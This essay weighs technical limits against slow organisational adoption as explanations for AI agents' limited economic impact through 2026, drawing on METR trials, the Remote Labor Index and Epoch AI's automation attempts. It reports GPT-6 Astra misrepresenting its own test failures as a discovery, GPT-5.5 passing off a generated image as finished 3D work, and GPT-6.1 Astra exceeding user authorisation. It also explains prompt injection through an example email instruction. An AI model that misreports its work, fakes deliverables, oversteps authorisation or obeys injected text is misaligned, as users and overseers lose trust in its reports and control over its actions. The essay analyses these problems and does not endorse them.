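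Patel has changed his forecast dates more than his explanation of AI's limits. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. That December he told Dwarkesh Podcast readers to expect weak early versions in 2026 and human-level learning after another five to ten years. On 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he forecast AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier that year he would have said this would take at least most of a decade.

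METR's report on Anthropic was part of Patel's evidence, and his new forecast depends on AI automating AI research and then using that research to solve the remaining problems. He has not concluded that today's models make good employees. Eleven days later, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) repeated that models are less productive because of the learning abilities they lack. Douglas's prediction therefore looks likely to fail, at least by Patel's standard.

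### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, and spreading those products through the economy. Each step has its own pace, so fast invention doesn't guarantee fast product development or adoption.

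"AI as Normal Technology" gives two reasons for expecting organisations to adopt AI slowly. The first is that where mistakes are dangerous, organisations should want evidence that a tool works before they rely on it, and gathering that evidence takes time. For example, the medical records company Epic sold hospitals software meant to warn them of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers checked it, they found that it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The second reason is that, in other work, a technology often brings large gains only after people reorganise what they do. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building around the flow of work.

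Electricity required new wiring and new buildings, while AI reaches people through computers they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor answer this objection by arguing that counting users exaggerates how much people use AI. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

Patel rejects this explanation in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), in a chapter headed "Economic diffusion lag is cope". He argues that a truly human-like AI would spread through firms faster than new employees do, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. He also points out that firms hire people all the time despite the risk of choosing badly.

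The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. If the sepsis software misses two thirds of cases, the obstacle to adoption is a technical limit, which the hospital that rejects it merely found by being cautious. They disagree about what would happen if a tool worked as well as an employee. Patel thinks firms would adopt it quickly, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that proving that it works, insuring it and rearranging the work would still take years.

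Events so far are compatible with both views. In November 2026, Hanania wrote in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement had clearly been right, which made the lack of disruption "even more puzzling". It is less puzzling if the improvement did not include some ability that jobs require, or if companies need more than two years to change.

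### What customers complain about

Some people blame the sellers, including Salesforce, Amazon and many start-ups, which advertised agents in 2025 as if they could do complicated work alone. *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports on a survey from March of that year, in which the research firm CB Insights asked more than 40 customers of agent companies about their problems. Nearly half mentioned reliability, and others mentioned security and difficulty connecting agents to their existing software. Many said the agents did not match the marketing.

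Some sellers also used the word "agent" for software that follows a fixed sequence of steps, which made it harder for customers to tell what products did and to compare them.

Hype explains why the forecasts for 2025 were too early and why some customers felt cheated, but not why the products fell short. Of the three complaints, reliability and security are technical limits, and integration is partly one, because a person would manage with the same awkward software. The survey also covers only firms that had bought agents. When the Census Bureau asked firms without AI in 2023 and 2024 why they didn't use it, the most common answer was that it didn't apply to their business. That may be true of a roofing company, for example, or the owner may not have looked into it.

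### METR's trials with programmers

Companies use agents most for programming, so evidence from programming should show whether AI saves time once people have adopted it. METR ran the best-known experiment on this question between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks from their own work, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

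The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers knew their projects very well, often from years of work on them, and much of what they knew was not written down anywhere a model could read. That fits Patel's argument well, although these programmers were also among the hardest people for AI to help.

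METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI appeared to cut the time tasks took by 18% for the ten returning programmers but only 4% for the 47 newcomers, whose confidence interval ran from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR considers these numbers unreliable because many programmers had become so attached to AI that they would not work without it. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people.

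One participant told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take two hours by hand and 4% less with AI, plus one of these 20-hour tasks. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and a little over 19 with AI, about half as long. If he submits only the nine, the measured saving is 4%.

This makes the second trial poor evidence of how much time AI saves, but good evidence about adoption. A year earlier, METR could pay programmers to work without AI on half of their tasks. By early 2026 a growing share refused, though there had been no legal or organisational change in between. In October 2025 Karpathy called the excitement about coding agents exaggerated, but in January he wrote that they had crossed a "threshold of coherence" around December. Use rose quickly after better models arrived, as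 one would expect if a technical limit had been in the way.

People's own estimates are not enough to establish how much they gain from AI. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing between 1.4 and 2 times as much value. The value gain is smaller partly because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. In the 2025 trial, participants thought their tasks took 80% of the usual time when they took 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents made the same error, they would actually be working about twice as fast. METR's own staff, who know about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey.

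### More code without many more releases

Faster programming does not automatically give a company more to sell. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

A release also requires people to decide what to build, test it, review it and fix what users report. If coding makes up a share s of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast, the number of releases should grow by a factor of:

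1 / (1 − s + s/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when s is about 0.36, so the result is what we would expect if coding had been a little over a third of the work and AI had sped up nothing else. That share is reasonable, so the gap between code and releases doesn't show that the extra code was worthless. But some of it may have been unnecessary, and the downloads suggest that users did not want much more software.

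Other data support the view that the work behind the code really has grown. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes to OpenAI's public Codex project between April 2025 and June 2026, and used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to make each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced what the models estimated to be more than 24 hours of such work. The trend is probably stronger at OpenAI than in an ordinary firm.

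These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with factories. A firm that gives its programmers agents but keeps the same meetings, reviews and release dates is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but left its machines where they were. But more capable agents could also take over testing and reviewing, and the firm would then have to reorganise less.

### Whole projects on the Remote Labor Index

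To measure the technical limit alone, researchers need work that meets no resistance from an organisation. The Remote Labor Index comes close. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built it with Scale AI, which supplies training data. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including 3D models, floor plans, animations and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of work, or about 25 per project. The agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

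When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed six of the projects, or 2.5%, which *Remote Labor Index* describes as near the floor. This was a very poor result for the year in which agents were supposed to join the workforce, and it is the clearest evidence of hype in this case. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 38 projects, or 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%.

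Better models were only part of the reason for the rise. The researchers also gave agents the standard commercial coding tools, more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each project until it approved the result or the budget of $50 ($150 for Fable 5) ran out. At a 15.8% success rate, a client who paid the full $150 for every attempt would spend about $950 per acceptable result, compared with an average freelancer's fee of about $600 for these projects. Many attempts cost less than the limit, and prices for a given level of ability fall quickly, but in mid-2026 an agent was not obviously cheaper than a person, even before counting the cost of checking its work.

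Checking agents' work is difficult because bad work can look good. For one project, an architect's client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. The researchers' automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the human judges' figure, although it ranked the AI models in nearly the right order. To catch such a fake, a judge must open the project in the right program and look around, and agents are still worst at operating that kind of software.

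This weakness is also relevant to a forecast that Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken made to Patel in 2025. They said that by the end of 2026 a person would be able to tell an agent to do their taxes, and it would find the receipts, chase missing invoices and file the return. Patel gave even odds that an agent could do this for a small business by 2028. He has since attributed the slow progress to reinforcement learning's need for tasks that thousands of copies of a model can attempt from the same starting point. Developers can easily copy a software project, but an online shop will block a thousand agents that all try to buy the same thing. Developers therefore have to build imitation websites, which takes a lot of labour until AI can build them.

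The index also complicates Patel's main argument, because learning on the job can't be the only thing models lack. Each project is self-contained, so a model doesn't need months of experience with the client, yet models still fail, usually because their work isn't good enough. The length of the work doesn't explain much either. Models did no worse on projects that took people longer, so METR's time horizons don't carry over to this kind of work. Agents couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some pieces of digital art that would take a person hours.

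A high score would still not mean that companies could do without employees. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks come with clear instructions and have few connections to other work. They expect AI that does better on these tasks to be more useful, but don't think this would show that it can do a whole job. Freelancers may also use the tools themselves. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, but it is what one would expect while agents still need someone to direct them.

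### When a firm wants to automate

Epoch AI has tried to hand over some of its employees' work to AI models, so reluctance to use them can't explain why they fell short. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet, and that every piece of work would have gone back for revision. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models, which would have left a manager who trusted the report worse off than one who had no report.

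*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that newer models did not meet the standard either. But Epoch AI has already removed one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates this task in its daily work, and it did not need years of reorganisation to do so.

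Companies' use of AI can jump even when its ability rises gradually. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of how well AI did on over 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. It found broad, steady improvement and little sign of sudden leaps in particular areas. But an employee still has to check a chart that is 90% right, so an employer may see almost no benefit until the last few faults disappear, and then hand the task to AI within weeks. If different tasks reach that point at different times, the economy as a whole would still change gradually.

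### Security as a technical limit

An agent can be accurate enough for a job but still too dangerous to use. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. If an email contains the sentence "forward the latest contracts to this address", an agent that sorts the mail may forward them. This is called prompt injection, and OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

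Reliability tests don't measure the danger from malicious messages, because attackers look for the cases in which an agent fails. If a malicious message fools an agent one time in 100, someone who sends 300 different messages has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of fooling it at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. One success may be enough to steal a customer database.

Willison argues that the danger is greatest when an agent has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. A company can make the agent much safer by removing any one of these, but the agent can then do fewer jobs. The agent that does someone's taxes needs all three, since it reads private records, opens invoices from strangers and writes to people about missing ones. The company could instead have a person approve each action, but this would take up much of the time the agent saves.

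Even without an attacker, agents can exceed what users have authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, tended to do this, and a more capable agent with the same tendency can do more damage. A firm that refuses to give such a system its passwords may look like a slow adopter in a survey. But a bolder or better-organised firm would face the same risk, and this obstacle to adoption would disappear only if developers made agents that keep to their instructions.

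### Models that companies could not buy

Developers and governments also restricted customers' access to some capable systems in 2026. They postponed releases, limited new models to selected users, or removed the most dangerous abilities from the public versions, usually because of hacking risks or doubts about control. A US government restriction on access to Fable 5 interrupted its testing on the Remote Labor Index, so The Decoder initially reported a score of 16.1% based on 218 of the 240 projects.

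This restraint probably had little effect on ordinary companies up to the end of 2026. Most of the delays came in the second half of 2026, too late to explain the disappointments of 2025. A company that has barely begun to use last year's models loses little when the next one is late. Firms such as Epoch AI, which are waiting for a model good enough to take over particular tasks, lose more. If the pauses last well into 2027, technical limits and restraint will become hard to separate as explanations, because a limit that a finished but unreleased model could remove is both technical and a result of restraint.

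### Which obstacle fits which work

The evidence points to different obstacles in different kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Main obstacle | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Few obstacles since about December 2025 | Many programmers now refuse to work without AI |
| Turning code into products people use | Slow adoption, and limited demand | Releases rose far less than code |
| Self-contained design, video and 3D projects | Technical limit: quality | Agents fail even when no organisation is in the way |
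| Jobs that depend on unwritten knowledge | Technical limit: learning on the job | Instructions and summaries replace experience poorly |
| Acting on messages from strangers with access to private data | Technical limit: security | One successful attack can outweigh the benefits |
| Medicine and other work with dangerous errors | Technical limit, then slow adoption | A tool has to work, and someone has to prove it |

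The fourth row is the most uncertain, because a firm could write down more of what its employees know. If that made today's agents much more useful, the obstacle would be better described as slow adoption than as a technical limit. Programming gives some support to this idea, since programmers already record much of a project's history in a form that a model can read. But METR's first group of programmers worked on such projects and still knew things that the models of early 2025 could not find in them.

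Technical limits explain most of what the table shows, which supports Patel's view over Narayanan and Kapoor's for 2025 and 2026. That conclusion should not be extended to later years, because companies have so far had few agents that could do a whole job, and their speed in adopting one has hardly been tested. The use of AI to write code and make charts spread fast because mistakes do little harm and an employee can check the result at once. Hospitals and insurers have neither advantage. As models improve, their delays are likely to depend less on what AI can do and more on how long it takes to establish that it is safe.
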